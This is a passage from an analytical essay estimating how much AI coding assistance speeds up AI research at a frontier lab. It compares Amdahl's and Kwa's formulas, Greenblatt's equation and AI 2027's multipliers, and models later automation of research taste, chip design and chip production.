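Kwa's calculation also gives a reason to doubt Amdahl's formula. If code were useless without a matching amount of thinking and planning, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could use at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much, so either extra code can partly replace other work or much of it has little value. Kwa finds it plausible that some of the code is padding or barely useful. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a figure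 in the middle of that range lowers the staff speed to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

The lab's overall speed therefore depends on which of these methods is right. The first three rows use Greenblatt's equation to convert staff speed, on the assumption that coding used to take half of researchers' time.

| How the lab's coding speeds up research | Staff speed | Progress multiplier | Overall acceleration |
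|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's formula, instant coding | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's formula, 8 times as much code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's formula, 100 times as much code | 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess | – | 5 | 3 |

The lab's AI does the same work in every row, but the lab crosses Anthropic's threshold in only two. Even a hundred times as much code doesn't produce a multiplier of 5 by itself. Reaching 5 also requires that abundant code lets a company get much more out of its chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland claim.

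Overall acceleration also depends on the comparison period. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, whereas METR's comparison was with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. The difference is small in this case, but it could be larger. If the lab had already reached 1.5 times its old pace a year ago, a threefold acceleration over the old pace would be only a doubling over the past year.

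### When the two halves interact

The half-and-half formula assumes that compute and software contribute separately. But software research needs chips for experiments, so growth in compute supports both halves.

If the lab's compute had stopped growing before it had any help from AI, progress would have fallen to half its old pace according to the formula. But experiment compute has a weight of 0.45 in Greenblatt's equation. If the lab's staff and experiment chips had been growing equally fast, software progress would also have eventually slowed by 45%, leaving the lab at about 28% of its old pace. The formula is therefore reasonable while compute stays on trend, as it does at the lab, but gives far too high a figure if compute stops growing.

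The multiplier also changes with compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI can make better use of large amounts of compute than people can, so a company's multiplier would rise if it suddenly got more chips, even if its AI didn't improve. To avoid this, they defined the multiplier for a company with OpenBrain's projected staff and chips. The lab's chips triple every year, so its multiplier might be 5 this year and higher next year with the same AI.

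In a related case, Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while staff became 3.5 times as fast, research effort would rise 5.1-fold, but only a factor of 2 would come from AI. Part of the increase would offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress would speed up by less.

That difficulty is also a problem for the conversion. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier deliberately leaves it out, while METR's 1.9 measures actual progress over about a year and so includes it. If the lab's AI made research effort five times as large and then never improved, the overall acceleration of 3 would be temporary. With r at 1.2, the lab would end up about 21 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and its pace would drift back to normal.

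### Adding research taste

If the definition also required AI to choose the experiments, the lab would not qualify until it had better AI.

With *AI 2027*'s figures, the wait is 4.8 months, because work that would take humans alone four years is sped up by a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25. The forecast assumes fixed compute. If the lab's training compute instead keeps tripling, each calendar year adds the equivalent of one ordinary year of software progress, and the wait falls to about 4.3 months. The assumption makes little difference over such a short time.

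Other forecasters expect a longer gap between automating coding and automating AI research than the one in *AI 2027*. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, and he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, a gap of a little over a year. By November he and his colleagues expected that researcher in 2027, so only the gap between the August dates is useful here. In April Greenblatt expected an automated coder in about four years and AI on a par with people across AI research in about five. If AI really had made Anthropic's staff four times as fast, he would have shortened those times to about 1.3 and 2.5 years, leaving the gap about the same. Subtracting medians gives only a rough figure, but most of these gaps are about three times as long as *AI 2027*'s.

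After the wait, a multiplier of 25 gives the lab an overall acceleration of 13. A multiplier of 8, Davidson and Houlden's central guess for full automation of software research, gives 4.5. These are starting speeds, and the lab's later speed depends on r and on its chips.

### Adding chip design, then chip production

If a definition also requires AI to design chips, the milestone comes later still, unless AI that can run AI research can also design chips. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip design after software and before chip production, but neither they nor the other forecasters say how long that step would take.

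Once factories are making the better chips, compute grows faster and software speeds up too, by an amount that depends on r. Suppose AI does all of the lab's research, and let c be the growth rate of its compute. Once the initial burst from automation has faded, effective compute grows at one of these rates:

- if research needs only AI labour: c / (1 − r)
- if experiments also need chips, with Greenblatt's weights: c × (1 + 0.45r) / (1 − 0.55r)

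The lab's old rate was 2c, half from compute and half from software. The table gives its new rate as a multiple of the old one. The doubling of chip growth in the last column is invented.

| r | Only AI labour matters | Experiments need chips | Experiments need chips, and chips grow twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | accelerates without limit | 2.3 | 4.5 |

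Doubling chip growth doubles the lab's long-run pace at every value of r in the table. The 0.8 in the top row means the lab ends up slower than it was before it had AI, because the formulas leave out the hiring that supported the old pace. The formulas also leave out any limit on software efficiency.

Adding chip production delays the milestone further, since AI would have to run factories and probably control robots. Nobody has estimated that delay either. The best guide to the effect on speed is Lifland's manual correction to the AI Futures Model, which partly reflects automated chip production. It added 17 percentage points to the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder, but only four to the chance within one year. So whether AI can make chips hardly matters for the lab in the first year, but it could matter a great deal by the third.

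### Boundary or parameter?

Forecasts would still disagree somewhat if everyone used the same boundary. In the software-only case, if the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, ten doublings take 25 months if r is 0.8 and about 2.5 months if r is 4, the value implied by *AI 2027*. This tenfold range comes from r alone and is wider than the range of estimates for adding research taste.

But people who estimate r don't all measure the same thing. In *AI 2027*, r also covers abilities that older methods could never have reached. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson multiplies r by 2 to allow for such gains, which they think is still too little. So part of the gap between Davidson's 1.2 and their 4 comes from disagreement about what counts as software progress.

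The move from *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model mixes the two kinds of change. Only about one year of the five-year delay in the superhuman coder forecast came from moving the boundary to make experiment compute an input. Replacing the superhuman coder with the weaker automated coder then made the headline date about a year earlier.

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model show the opposite pattern. Even when both set r for software to 1.25, only GATE practically rules out a fast takeoff from software alone, mainly because it doesn't let AI's labour contribute directly to research. GATE also caps software at 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency, while the Full Takeoff Model's default cap is a trillion. The cap mainly affects how capable the AI is at the end of a software explosion, and has little effect on how long the explosion lasts. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the cap, and the first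 doubling took a month, the lab would reach GATE's cap in about seven months and the Full Takeoff Model's in about nine.

All these steps depend on AI learning to code first, then to choose experiments, then to design chips and finally to make them. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that AI research needs such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate general labour first. In that case a company like the lab might never exist for long, and the narrow and wide definitions would give similar dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first and easy access to the data, and that the work is mostly cognitive. They add that coding has been among the jobs most open to automation so far. Progress since their reply supports them on coding, but not yet on choosing experiments.
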